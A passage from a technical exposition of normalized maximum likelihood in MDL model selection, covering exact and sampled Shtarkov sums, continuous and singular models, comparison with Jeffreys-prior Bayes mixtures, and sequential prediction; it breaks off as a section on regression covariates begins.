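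The same problem arises in Bayesian networks, which describe how each of several variables depends on some of the others. *On Model Selection, Bayesian Networks, and the Fisher Information Integral* reports that the integral term dominates the formula unless there are more observations than parameters. It also reports that the criterion favors complex networks unless the sample is extremely large. Grünwald considers the approximation reasonably accurate for many regression models and exponential families, even in small samples, but he cites work by Foster and Stine showing that, in general, $k$ must be much smaller than $n$.

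### Exact sums for categories

Some models don't need the approximation. The coin's Shtarkov sum has $2^n$ terms, but sequences with the same number of heads have the same maximized likelihood, so the terms fall into $n+1$ groups. With more categories, grouping alone is not enough, because 100 observations in ten categories can produce 4.3 trillion different sets of counts.

A recurrence avoids listing them. Let $C(K,n)$ be the Shtarkov sum for $n$ observations in $K$ categories with unknown probabilities. Then

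$$C(K+2,n) = C(K+1,n) + \frac{n}{K}\,C(K,n).$$

The starting values are $C(1,n) = 1$ and the coin's sum, $C(2,n)$. For ten observations, three categories give $4.66 + 10 = 14.66$, and four give $14.66 + 5 \times 4.66 = 37.96$. Two more steps give 181.7 for a six-sided die of unknown bias, a complexity of 7.51 bits. Rissanen's formula gives 5.63 bits for the die, and BIC gives 8.30. For the hundred observations in ten categories, the calculation takes the 101 terms of the coin's sum and eight further steps.

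Roos credits Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2007) with the linear-time method for this model. The recurrence follows from identities that Nicorici, Yli-Harja and Astola (2007), in *Stochastic complexity of vectors containing cluster structure*, use for a related sum. Define the power series

$$B(z) = \sum_{n=0}^\infty \frac{n^n}{n!}z^n.$$

When $B$ is multiplied by itself $K$ times, the coefficient of $z^n$ is $\frac{n^n}{n!}C(K,n)$, because the multiplication runs through every way of dividing $n$ observations among $K$ categories. The series also satisfies $zB' = B^3 - B^2$, so

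$$z\,\frac{d}{dz}B^K = K\left(B^{K+2} - B^{K+1}\right).$$

Differentiating and multiplying by $z$ multiplies the coefficient of $z^n$ by $n$. Comparing coefficients on both sides gives the recurrence $n\,C(K,n) = K\,[C(K+2,n) - C(K+1,n)]$.

Myung and colleagues used exact sums of this kind to apply NML to an experiment on how people learn categories. The experiment produced six learning curves, one for each type of category structure, and psychologists had judged by eye which curves were the same. Treating all six as different gives a misfit of 14,518 nats and a complexity of 343, for a total of 14,861. Merging the third, fourth and fifth raises the misfit to 14,597 but lowers the complexity to 237, for a total of 14,834. This grouping gives the shortest description of the six they report and agrees with the psychologists' judgment.

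### Estimating the sum by sampling

When no recurrence is available, random sampling can estimate the sum. Roos draws data sets from a distribution $q$ that is easy to sample and averages the ratio of maximized likelihood to probability, since

$$C_n = \sum_{x^n} q(x^n)\,\frac{m(x^n)}{q(x^n)} = E_q\!\left[\frac{m(X^n)}{q(X^n)}\right].$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the regret of $q$, so the method works best when $q$ has nearly the same regret on every data set. If $q$ were NML itself, one draw would give the exact answer. For two coin tosses, taking $q$ to be a fair coin gives ratios of 4 when the tosses agree and 1 when they differ, while the add-half rule gives 2.67 and 2. The ratios average 2.5 under either choice, but they vary much less under the add-half rule.

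For the Markov chains of order 5, Roos sampled from the add-half rule's extension to several letters. Thirty estimates, each based on a single random sequence, ranged from about 5450 to 5650 bits. This spread is small compared with the differences in complexity between chains of different orders, so even one draw was usually enough to choose an order. Another model would need its own sampling distribution, and a poor choice can make the estimates converge very slowly.

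### Continuous data

With continuous data, the Shtarkov sum becomes an integral over all possible data sets. For 100 measurements of two quantities each, this is an integral in 200 dimensions. Grouping data sets by their estimate would reduce it to an integral over parameter values:

$$\int m(x^n)\,dx^n = \int g(\theta;\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $g(t;\theta)$ is the density of the estimate at $t$ when the true parameter value is $\theta$. Take a normal distribution with variance 1, and count only data sets whose average lies in an interval of width 10. The average of 100 observations has a density of $\sqrt{100/2\pi}$, or 3.99, at its own center. The integral is therefore 39.9 and the complexity 3.69 nats, with no calculation in 100 dimensions. In this example Rissanen's formula has no remainder at all.

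Researchers used this identity for years without a proof for continuous data. For discrete data, one adds up the probabilities of all data sets with the same estimate. With continuous data, this sum is zero because the data sets that share an estimate, for example an average of exactly 2, form a slice of zero volume. Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi (2024), in *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models*, proved the identity with the *coarea formula* from geometry. The formula measures each slice by its own lower-dimensional area and divides by a factor for how quickly the estimate changes between slices.

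Their proof requires the estimate to change smoothly with the data. The lasso breaks this condition because it sets some regression coefficients to exactly zero, and its estimates have kinks where a coefficient enters or leaves the model. Lau and Choi (2026), in *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models*, extend the method to such estimators. This works mainly because, by a classical theorem, a function whose rate of change is bounded can have kinks only on a set of zero volume, which contributes nothing to the integral. Lau and Choi also show that the derivatives standard machine-learning software returns at a kink don't change the result.

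Lau and Choi compute the integral with a random walk among the data sets that share an estimate. Each step proposes a small move and projects it back onto that set. They ran the sampler on a lasso problem with 2000 candidate variables, and in their experiments models chosen by the resulting criterion predicted about as well as those chosen by cross-validation, without setting any data aside. However, the computation required grows with the cube of the combined number of observations and active variables, and they present the sampler as a reference method rather than a fast one.

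### When the parameter count is wrong

Lau and Choi exclude *singular* models, in which different parameter values give the same distribution or the Fisher information matrix has a determinant of zero. Neural networks are singular because, for example, the weights on a unit's inputs have no effect when the weight on its output is zero.

Rissanen's formula can fail when a model has redundant parameters. Suppose a coin's bias is $\frac12 + \frac{ab}{4}$, where $a$ and $b$ both lie between −1 and 1. The model has two parameters, but it contains only the coins with biases from 1/4 to 3/4. Changing $a$ and $b$ while keeping their product fixed leaves the bias unchanged, so the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero everywhere and Rissanen's formula with $k = 2$ gives a complexity of minus infinity. For ten tosses, BIC's two-parameter penalty is 3.32 bits, while the exact complexity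 is 1.22 bits. The redundancy doesn't affect the exact value because the Shtarkov sum depends only on the distributions in the model. Replacing $ab$ with a single parameter removes the redundancy here, but in a neural network the amount of redundancy varies across the parameter space.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, replace the parameter count with a measure from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for such models. They prove that if some member of the model generated the data, there is a two-part code whose excess length over the true distribution is

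$$\lambda\ln n - (r-1)\ln\ln n + O(1) \text{ nats}.$$

The *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ and the *multiplicity* $r$ describe how the volume of parameter values with divergence below $\varepsilon$ from the true distribution shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases. For small $\varepsilon$, this volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda(\ln\frac1\varepsilon)^{r-1}$. In a regular model, these parameter values form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{k/2}$, so $\lambda = k/2$ and $r = 1$, and the excess has the usual leading term of $\frac k2\ln n$.

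The code assigns each distribution a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of its neighborhood's share of the parameter space, with $\varepsilon$ of order $1/n$. Distributions that many parameter values produce therefore get short codewords. In the two-parameter coin model, the product $ab$ is close to zero over a large part of the square of possible values, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $r = 2$ for the fair coin. With $n = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the codeword is about 1.7 bits long for the fair coin and about 5.8 bits for a coin with bias 0.7.

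The result is not a theorem about NML, because the two-part code favors whatever the parameterization repeats most often, while NML does not depend on the parameterization. The theorem also concerns data from a member of the model rather than the worst case over all data sets, and it does not give the value of the Shtarkov sum for any network.

Urdshals and colleagues also compared estimates of the learning coefficient with how far they could compress Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters before performance fell by a set amount. Models with larger estimated coefficients tended to be less compressible. When they compressed the models by storing the weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports the coefficient as a practical measure of complexity, but the experiments cannot check the estimates directly because nobody knows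 the coefficient's true value for networks of this size.

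## How does NML compare with averaging over a prior?

The main rival to NML is the Bayes mixture. It gives each parameter value a weight $w(\theta)$, with a total weight of 1, and averages the model's distributions:

$$p_w(x^n) = \int p_\theta(x^n)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The weights form the *prior*, and Bayesian statisticians call the average the *marginal likelihood* of the model. They compare two models by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, the *Bayes factor*. Grünwald and Roos point out that MDL model selection coincides with the Bayes factor method when mixtures represent the models.

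The result of averaging depends on the prior. For a coin, a uniform prior over the bias gives Laplace's rule, while a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ gives the add-half rule. Encoding ten heads in ten tosses takes 3.46 bits with the uniform prior, 2.50 with the other prior, and 2.22 with NML.

### The prior that comes closest to NML

When $n$ is large, the likelihood is negligible except near the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. The log likelihood is roughly a parabola there, so the likelihood is a bell-shaped curve of height $m(x^n)$, and a smooth prior hardly changes across it. The integral is then approximately the prior density at the estimate times the volume under the bell:

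$$p_w(x^n) \approx m(x^n)\,w(\hat\theta)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{k/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det I(\hat\theta)}}.$$

This is *Laplace's approximation*. It gives the mixture a regret, in nats, of

$$\frac k2\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \ln\frac{\sqrt{\det I(\hat\theta)}}{w(\hat\theta)} + o(1).$$

Rissanen's formula for the regret of NML has the same first term, followed by $\ln\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta$. Subtracting it leaves

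$$\text{regret}(p_w, x^n) - \ln C_n = \ln\frac{w_J(\hat\theta)}{w(\hat\theta)} + o(1), \qquad w_J(\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}}{\int\sqrt{\det I(t)}\,dt}.$$

The density $w_J$ is the *Jeffreys prior*. If the mixture uses it, the difference between the two code lengths vanishes as $n$ grows. Any other continuous prior has a lower density than $w_J$ somewhere, because both integrate to 1, and its regret stays above NML's when the estimate falls there. For 1000 tosses, the uniform prior has about 0.7 bits less regret than NML if 500 are heads, but about 1.6 bits more if 990 are.

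Grünwald and Roos extend the calculation to NML with a luckiness function $v$, which corresponds to a prior proportional to $v(\theta)\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$. A uniform prior on a coin's bias therefore behaves like NML with $v(\theta) = \sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, which has higher regret for very biased coins.

The agreement holds for exponential families, as long as the estimate stays away from the edge of the parameter space.

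### Half a bit at the edge

A run of $n$ heads puts the estimate at $\theta = 1$, the edge of the parameter range, where the likelihood $\theta^n$ is highest. On the scale $\varphi = 2\arcsin\sqrt\theta$, where the Jeffreys prior is uniform, the likelihood near this peak is only half of a bell curve, and that half is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the approximation assumes. The integral is therefore smaller than the approximation predicts by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

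The add-half rule confirms this. Its probability for $n$ heads is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac56\cdots\frac{2n-1}{2n} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}},$$

so its regret is about $\frac12\ln(\pi n)$, while that of NML is about $\frac12\ln(\pi n/2)$. The difference approaches $\frac12\ln 2$, or 0.35 nats, which is half a bit. It is 0.28 bits for ten tosses and 0.48 bits for 1000. With more categories, each category beyond the first adds another half bit, which makes 4.5 bits for ten categories. Watanabe and colleagues warn that such differences can matter in practice, because very small changes to the prior can have significant effects when one learns the structure of a Bayesian network.

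Qun Xie and Andrew Barron closed the gap in 2000 by moving some of the prior's weight toward the edges. For the coin, they put a weight of $\varepsilon/2$ on each of the biases $1/n$ and $1-1/n$ and spread the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ according to the Jeffreys prior. A coin with bias $1-1/n$ gives $n$ heads a probability of about 0.37, so even a small weight on it considerably raises the mixture's probability for that sequence. The change increases the regret on other sequences by at most $-\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ bits. Xie and Barron proposed $\varepsilon = n^{-1/8}$, which makes this increase tend to zero as $n$ grows.

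The modified prior approaches this limit slowly. For 1000 tosses, $\varepsilon$ is 0.42 and a sequence with 500 heads takes an extra 0.79 bits, more than the gap the change was meant to close. The modified prior has a smaller worst-case regret than the plain Jeffreys prior only beyond about 18,000 tosses. Watanabe and colleagues got much better results by choosing $\varepsilon$ numerically. At 1000 tosses, an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.04 gives a worst-case regret of 5.37 bits, compared with 5.33 for NML.

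They also found a simpler prior. It changes the add-half rule so that the number added to each count is

$$\alpha_n = \frac12 - \frac{\ln 2}{2\ln n}$$

instead of 1/2. For 1000 tosses this is 0.45. Watanabe and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret of this mixture converges to that of NML, for any fixed number of categories. The table shows the regret of each representative for 1000 tosses, in bits.

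| Representative | 1000 heads | 500 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 9.97 | 4.66 |
| Jeffreys prior | 5.81 | 5.31 |
| Xie and Barron, $\varepsilon = n^{-1/8}$ | 3.51 | 6.10 |
| Add 0.45 to each count | 5.36 | 5.42 |
| NML | 5.33 | 5.33 |

These results assume many observations per category. Jääsaari (2017), in *Minimax Optimal Bayes Mixtures for Memoryless Sources*, studied the opposite case, which occurs in natural language processing and genetics. When the number of categories exceeds about 2.5 times the number of observations, the best number to add to each count is 1/3. For 100 observations, the theorem applies to 252 or more categories. As the number of categories grows, the worst-case regret of this mixture also approaches that of NML.

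### Models outside the exponential families

A second failure can occur even when the estimate is far from any edge. The width of the bell depends on how sharply the likelihood of the *observed* data curves at its peak, while the Jeffreys prior uses the Fisher information, which is the *expected* curvature. In an exponential family the two are equal at the estimate. In other families they can differ, and the Jeffreys mixture then has an additional regret of

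$$\frac12\ln\frac{\det\hat I(\hat\theta, x^n)}{\det I(\hat\theta)},$$

where $\hat I$ is the observed curvature per observation.

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a simple example. Suppose its center is unknown but lies in a fixed interval. The Fisher information is 1/2 everywhere. If all the observations are equal, the observed curvature is 2, four times as large, and the additional regret is $\frac12\ln 4$ nats, or 1 bit. More data of the same kind do not reduce it. Another prior on the center cannot remove it either, because such data can occur around any point of the interval, and no prior can have twice the Jeffreys density everywhere.

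Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, show that for general smooth families outside the exponential class, no mixture of the model's own members reaches the minimax regret, even in the limit. Their solution is to mix in some distributions from outside the model. For one parameter, these have the form

$$p_{\theta,\beta}(x^n) = p_\theta(x^n)\,\exp\!\left\{n\beta\left[\hat I(\theta,x^n) - I(\theta)\right] - \psi_n(\theta,\beta)\right\},$$

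where $\psi_n$ makes the total probability 1. A positive $\beta$ favors data with more curvature than expected, and a negative $\beta$ favors data with less. Most of the prior stays on the original model, at $\beta = 0$, with the Jeffreys density. A small remainder covers values of $\beta$ near zero. When the curvatures differ by a fixed amount, some of the added distributions give the data a probability that is larger by a factor growing exponentially with $n$, which more than makes up for their small weight.

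If a member of the model generates the data, a large difference between the curvatures becomes very unlikely as $n$ grows. The plain Jeffreys mixture therefore still achieves the smallest worst-case *redundancy* in the limit, as Takeuchi and Barron note. The enlargement is needed only for a guarantee that covers every data set.

### Exact mixtures with negative weights

The comparison so far concerns large samples. Barron, Roos and Watanabe found an exact relationship for samples of any size, in models where the likelihood depends on the data only through a summary with finitely many possible values. For $n$ coin tosses, this summary is the number of heads, which has $M = n+1$ possible values.

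Each member of the model gives a list of $M$ probabilities, one for each value of the summary. Choose $M$ members whose lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Any list of $M$ numbers is then a weighted sum of these lists, including the list of maximized likelihoods. It follows that

$$m(x^n) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} W_k\,p_{\theta_k}(x^n)$$

for every data set, though some of the weights $W_k$ may be negative. Adding up both sides over all data sets shows that the weights total $C_n$, so dividing them by $C_n$ gives NML.

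Barron, Roos and Watanabe give an example in which negative weights are unavoidable. A single observation has three possible outcomes, and the model consists of the distributions (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). Each outcome has a maximized likelihood of 1/2, so NML gives each a probability of 1/3. But every distribution in the model gives the middle outcome a probability of at least 3/7, so any average with nonnegative weights does too. The weights −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3 reproduce NML. The negative weights apply only to the unobserved parameter values, and the probabilities of the outcomes are all positive.

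For the coin, the weights depend heavily on which biases one uses. On an evenly spaced grid, some weights are negative from ten tosses on, and by 40 tosses some weights are in the tens of millions. Sums of such large numbers with opposite signs are prone to rounding errors. If the biases are evenly spaced on the line $\varphi$ instead, the weights are positive in the cases Barron, Roos and Watanabe plotted, nearly equal in the middle and higher at the ends. They also optimized the positions of the biases and found ordinary mixtures that matched NML to within a tenth of a percent on every sequence, for up to 500 tosses.

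Writing the NML distribution as a mixture makes its predictions easier to compute. To find the NML probability of the first ten tosses out of 30, the direct method sums the probabilities of all $2^{20}$ (about a million) continuations. Each member of the mixture gives the probability of the first ten tosses directly, so once the weights are known, a sum of 31 terms is enough. For two tosses, the mixture puts weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the biases 0, 1/2 and 1. The probability of heads on the first toss is then $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5$, and the probability of two heads is $0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.4$. A head therefore follows a head with probability $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$.

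### The case for a prior

A prior can contain real knowledge that NML leaves out unless the statistician adds a luckiness function. Suppose a workshop sells fair coins and bent coins, and long experience shows that the bent ones have biases close to 0.7. A prior with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.045 expresses this. Encoding seven heads in ten tosses takes 8.88 bits under the bent-coin model with this prior and 10 bits under the fair-coin model, so the Bayes factor favors the bent coin. With NML, the bent-coin model takes 11.03 bits because the code also covers biases that no bent coin from this workshop has, so NML selects the fair coin.

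Such knowledge often comes from earlier studies. *hdbayes* (2025) describes software that builds priors for regression models from historical data. It also warns that many of these priors are not normalized, which is harmless for estimating parameters but can make Bayes factors wrong.

Bayesian methods also give the probability that each model is true, given the data. If $P(M_k)$ is the prior probability of model $M_k$, *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) gives the standard formula

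$$P(M_k \mid x^n) = \frac{P(M_k)\,p(x^n \mid M_k)}{\sum_j P(M_j)\,p(x^n \mid M_j)},$$

where $p(x^n \mid M_k)$ is the marginal likelihood. If the workshop sells equal numbers of both kinds, the coin in the example is bent with a probability of 0.68. Someone deciding whether to bet on it can use that number directly. One could put NML probabilities into the same formula, but the result would not be a degree of belief, because NML does not start from one.

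*BayesFlow 2* (2026) notes that marginal likelihoods already penalize flexible models because they are normalized. A Bayesian therefore does not need NML to prevent overfitting.

The strongest mathematical argument for averaging over a prior concerns average performance. Barron, Roos and Watanabe cite a general result that, if a member of the model generated the data, only Bayes mixtures and certain limits of them have redundancy that cannot be reduced under every member at once. In their three-outcome example, NML has a redundancy of 0.58 bits under each of the first two members and 0.03 under the third. Using the third member as the representative, which amounts to a prior with all its weight there, lowers these figures to 0.51, 0.51 and 0. A statistician who is certain that the model is correct and cares about expected code length therefore has no reason to use NML here.

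### The case for a guarantee

In the same examples, the prior's advantages come with higher regret on some outcomes. In the three-outcome model, the third member has a regret of 0.81 bits on the first and last outcomes, compared with 0.58 for NML. Its lower redundancy does not help if some other process generates the data and keeps producing those outcomes.

A prior based on mistaken knowledge can require many more bits than NML. If the workshop changes its machine and the next coin lands tails ten times, the bent-coin prior needs 16.0 bits, while NML needs 2.22. Even a uniform prior, which seems to assume nothing, needs almost 10 bits for 1000 heads, nearly twice as many as NML. Grünwald and Roos note that any continuous prior that is positive everywhere keeps the regret within a constant of $\frac k2\ln n$ as long as the estimate stays away from the edge of the parameter space. But that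 constant depends on the prior and can be large enough to decide a comparison between models. A mixture therefore has a good worst-case guarantee only if the statistician chooses its prior with the worst case in mind.

### Is NML objective Bayes in other words?

Objective Bayesians look for priors that follow from the model rather than from anyone's opinions, and the Jeffreys prior is the best-known candidate. In *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, a survey of three approaches to model selection, Lanterman (2000) described stochastic complexity as "almost equivalent" to using this prior and saw no obstacle to Bayesians adopting Rissanen's methods.

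When Rissanen used mixtures, he rejected the Bayesian reading of the weights. He regarded them as a way of combining distributions, not as probabilities that a parameter value is true. Shalizi, reviewing Rissanen's book, reports that Rissanen also rejected using probabilities for degrees of belief. Grünwald argues in his tutorial that MDL avoids some of the Bayesian approach's difficulties of interpretation, especially when the statistician already knows that every candidate model is false. In that case, it is hard to say what a prior probability of 0.3 for a model would mean.

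The two methods differ in substance because matching NML can require a prior that cannot be read as a belief. For a coin, matching NML at the edge of the parameter range requires a prior that changes with the number of tosses, though a belief about a coin should not depend on how often someone plans to toss it. Outside the exponential families, the prior has to cover distributions that are not in the model, and in the three-outcome example it needs negative weights. In a few models, an ordinary prior reproduces NML exactly at every horizon.

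The near-agreement gives the Jeffreys prior limited support. It shows that the prior protects well against large regret in regular models with plenty of data, but not that it describes ignorance or that anyone should believe it. Harold Jeffreys derived the prior in 1946 from the requirement that the result should not depend on how one labels the parameters. José Bernardo reached it in 1979 by choosing the prior under which the data are expected to reveal as much as possible about the parameter. In information theory, the mixture with this prior has the smallest worst-case redundancy. Bernardo's "objective" prior therefore solves a minimax problem, and this form of objective Bayes could equally be described as minimax coding.

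Lanterman points out that the Jeffreys prior depends on the likelihood, so it changes when one measures an object with a different instrument, while ordinary prior knowledge about the object stays the same. It even depends on the rule for ending an experiment. If someone tosses a coin with probability of heads $\theta$ a fixed number of times, the prior is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$. If they toss it until a fixed number of heads has appeared, the prior is proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which gives more weight to small values of $\theta$. This dependence makes little sense if the prior represents a belief about the coin, but it is reasonable if the prior is meant to protect against regret, because the two experiments can produce different data sets.

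Chris Wallace, whose minimum message length method uses real priors, objected to the search for a neutral starting point. Lanterman quotes him and his co-author Freeman, who held that a statistician always knows something in advance and has "no easy substitute for thinking what it is". The workshop example supports them when the information is reliable. A statistician who has such information and still uses NML with equal weights accepts worse performance on the workshop's coins to guard against coins it does not make.

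## What changes when data arrive one at a time or come with covariates?

A prior that reproduces NML for a coin has to change with the number of tosses because the NML distribution itself changes. Suppose a forecaster has to state a probability before each toss, and the first toss is heads. As before, NML for two tosses gives a second head a probability of 0.800. For three tosses, the maximized likelihood is 1 for HHH and TTT and 4/27 for each of the six mixed sequences, so the Shtarkov sum is 26/9. The probability that the sequence starts with two heads is then

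$$\frac{1 + 4/27}{26/9} = \frac{31}{78} \approx 0.397,$$

and dividing by 0.5, the probability of a first head, gives the second head a probability of 0.795. The *horizon* is the number of outcomes for which a distribution is designed. With a horizon of ten tosses, the probability of the second head is 0.780. As the horizon grows, it approaches 0.75, the prediction of the add-half rule.

The NML distributions for different horizons therefore do not form a single random process, which Rissanen and Roos count among the method's shortcomings. Dividing the NML probability of three tosses by that of the first two does not give valid conditional probabilities. After HT, heads and tails each get 0.513, for a total of 1.026. To predict with NML, a forecaster has to know in advance how many observations there will be.

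For a coin, guessing the wrong horizon adds little regret. If the forecaster prepares for three tosses and the data stop at HH, the regret is 1.33 bits instead of 1.32. The increase is larger when the data stop long before the horizon. Watanabe and colleagues show that it approaches half a bit for a run of heads, and that each category beyond two adds another half bit.

No single process avoids this loss at all horizons. Watanabe and colleagues first proved this only for processes whose regret never falls too far below that of NML on any sequence. Watanabe and Roos removed the restriction for coins and models with more categories in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret by Horizon-Dependent and Horizon-Independent Strategies* (2015), proving that the worst-case regret of a horizon-independent distribution cannot converge to the minimax regret in these models.

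### Treating each outcome as the last

A forecaster who does not know the horizon can pretend that the next outcome is the last one. For each possible next outcome, she adds it to the data, finds the maximized likelihood of the longer sequence, and then normalizes:

$$p(x_t \mid x^{t-1}) = \frac{m(x^{t-1}, x_t)}{\sum_y m(x^{t-1}, y)}.$$

*Sequential NML* refits the model to the past data plus each candidate next outcome before predicting, unlike the sequential plug-in distribution. After one head, the maximized likelihoods are $m(HH) = 1$ and $m(HT) = 1/4$, so heads gets a probability of $1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8$. The probability of heads is 0.871 after HH and 0.5 after HT.

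Takimoto and Warmuth (2000), in *The Last-Step Minimax Algorithm*, studied a closely related rule that also treats the current outcome as the last but must predict with a member of the model. For a coin the two rules are the same, because every distribution on one toss is a coin with some bias. In other models, sequential NML can predict with a distribution outside the model. Kotłowski and Grünwald (2011), in *Maximum Likelihood vs. Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood in On-line Density Estimation*, proved that the regret of sequential NML in general exponential families is at most $\frac k2\ln n$ nats plus a bounded remainder. The plain maximum likelihood forecaster needs bounded data even to keep its regret growing logarithmically.

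The table compares three distributions on three tosses, with regrets in bits. The sequences that start with tails follow by symmetry.

| Tosses | NML for three tosses | Regret | Sequential NML | Regret | Add-half rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 0.346 | 1.53 | 0.348 | 1.52 | 0.313 | 1.68 |
| HHT | 0.0513 | 1.53 | 0.0516 | 1.52 | 0.0625 | 1.25 |
| HTH | 0.0513 | 1.53 | 0.0500 | 1.57 | 0.0625 | 1.25 |
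| HTT | 0.0513 | 1.53 | 0.0500 | 1.57 | 0.0625 | 1.25 |

Sequential NML comes within 0.04 bits of the minimax regret here. For long sequences of coin tosses, its worst-case regret exceeds the minimax regret by at most about 0.40 bits, compared with 0.50 for the add-half rule (the Jeffreys mixture). Neither rule needs to know the number of tosses in advance, and the add-half rule is simpler.

Watanabe and colleagues tested the effect of looking further ahead, using a rule that normalizes over the last $k$ outcomes together. They ran it with $k$ equal to 1, 10, 100 and 1000 on a sequence that alternates between heads and tails. A larger $k$ gave a smaller regret, but for each $k$ the gap to NML kept growing with the length of the sequence. In general, the computation also grows exponentially with $k$.

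Short-sighted prediction works this well because of log loss. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) gives an example in which it fails completely under a different loss. In each round, a learner divides one unit of weight between two experts and loses whatever weight is on the expert who errs. Suppose the experts err in turn. When they are tied, the learner splits the weight evenly and loses 1/2. When one is ahead, the learner treats the round as the last and puts all the weight on the leader, who then errs, so the learner loses 1. The learner loses 3/4 per round on average while each expert loses 1/2, so the regret after $T$ rounds is $T/4$.

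### When nothing is lost

In some models, sequential NML is exactly optimal. To see when, write its regret as a product of the normalizing steps:

$$\text{regret}(x^n) = \log \prod_{t=1}^n \frac{\sum_y m(x^{t-1}, y)}{m(x^{t-1})},$$

where $m$ of the empty sequence is 1. The last factor involves only the first $n-1$ outcomes, so the regret does not depend on the last outcome. The table shows this for HHH and HHT, which have the same regret.

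A distribution is *exchangeable* if reordering the outcomes does not change their probability. If the outcomes are independent and identically distributed under every distribution in the model, reordering does not change the maximized likelihood either. When sequential NML is exchangeable, its regret is therefore the same for every order of the data. That regret does not depend on the last outcome, and any outcome could come last, so it does not depend on any of them. Sequential NML then has equal regret on all data sets, and its probabilities total 1, so by Shtar'kov's theorem it is NML for every horizon. Conversely, NML is always exchangeable in such a model, so sequential NML can match it only if it is exchangeable too. For the coin, sequential NML is not exchangeable, because it gives HHT a probability of 0.0516 and HTH only 0.0500.

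Hedayati and Bartlett (2012), in *Exchangeability Characterizes Optimality of Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Prediction*, proved this equivalence. They also showed that in exponential families, a Bayes mixture predicts optimally under the same condition, and its prior must be the Jeffreys prior. Harremoës (2013), in *Extendable MDL*, gives an easier way to show the connection with the Jeffreys prior.

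The normal model with variance 1 and unknown mean passes the test. If $\hat\mu_i$ is the average of the first $i$ outcomes, adding an outcome $x$ increases the smallest possible sum of squares by $\frac{i}{i+1}(x-\hat\mu_i)^2$. Sequential NML therefore predicts with a normal distribution centered on $\hat\mu_i$ with variance $1 + 1/i$. The Bayes mixture with a flat prior, which is the Jeffreys prior for this model, makes the same prediction. The normalizing factor at each step is $\sqrt{2\pi(1+1/i)}$, which depends on the number of outcomes but not on their values.

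This calculation must start from the second outcome because the Shtarkov integral of the unrestricted normal model is infinite. The exact agreement therefore holds for *conditional NML*, which takes one or more initial outcomes as given and minimizes the worst-case regret over the rest.

Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues (2013), in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families*, found all the one-parameter exponential families in which the agreement holds. There are three:

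- normal distributions with a fixed variance and any mean;
- gamma distributions with a fixed shape and any scale, which include the exponential distributions;
- Tweedie distributions of order 3/2, which describe the sum of a random number of exponentially distributed amounts, where the number follows a Poisson distribution.

Smooth one-to-one transformations of the outcomes, including linear changes of scale and origin, also preserve the property. The Pareto, Rayleigh and Lévy families therefore have it too, since they are transformed gamma distributions. The Bernoulli and Poisson models are not on the list.

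The proof compares the Jeffreys mixture with the maximized likelihood. In an exponential family, their ratio is proportional to

$$\int e^{-nD(\hat\theta\,\|\,\theta)}\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two members. The mixture has equal regret on all data sets exactly when this integral is the same for every estimate $\hat\theta$. For the normal model, $D$ depends only on the distance between the two means and $I$ is constant, so moving the estimate does not change the integral.

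For other families, Bartlett and colleagues expanded the integral in powers of $1/n$ and required each term to be constant. The first condition concerns the standard deviation $\sigma$ as a function of the mean $\mu$:

$$\left(\frac{d\sigma}{d\mu}\right)^2 + 3\sigma\frac{d^2\sigma}{d\mu^2} = \text{constant}.$$

In the Poisson family $\sigma = \sqrt\mu$, and the left side is $-1/(2\mu)$, which changes with the mean. In a gamma family with a fixed shape, $\sigma$ is proportional to $\mu$, so the left side is constant. In the Tweedie family $\sigma$ is proportional to $\mu^{3/4}$, and the two terms cancel. Higher-order terms rule out the remaining candidates.

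Horizon independence also requires the parameter to have its full natural range. At the edge of a restricted range, the integral approaches half its interior value, for the same reason that the Jeffreys mixture does badly on runs of heads. A statistician who limits the mean of a normal model to make ordinary NML finite therefore loses horizon independence. None of the three families has a finite Shtarkov integral, so ordinary NML depends on the horizon in every one-parameter exponential family where it exists.

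Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that ordinary NML depends on the horizon in arbitrary models. Taken literally, this is too broad, because if a model contains only a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, NML gives each constant sequence a probability of 1/2 at every horizon. With several parameters, the known cases of exact agreement are products of the families above and normal models in which the mean and the overall scale of the covariance are both unknown.

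### Covariates fixed in advance

In regression, the data consist of *responses* and *covariates*, the quantities used to predict them. Suppose a factory's threads all break at the same load, which is 1 kg, 2 kg, 3 kg or some load above 3 kg. The model has four members, one for each possibility. The covariate is the load hung on a new thread, and the response is whether the thread breaks.

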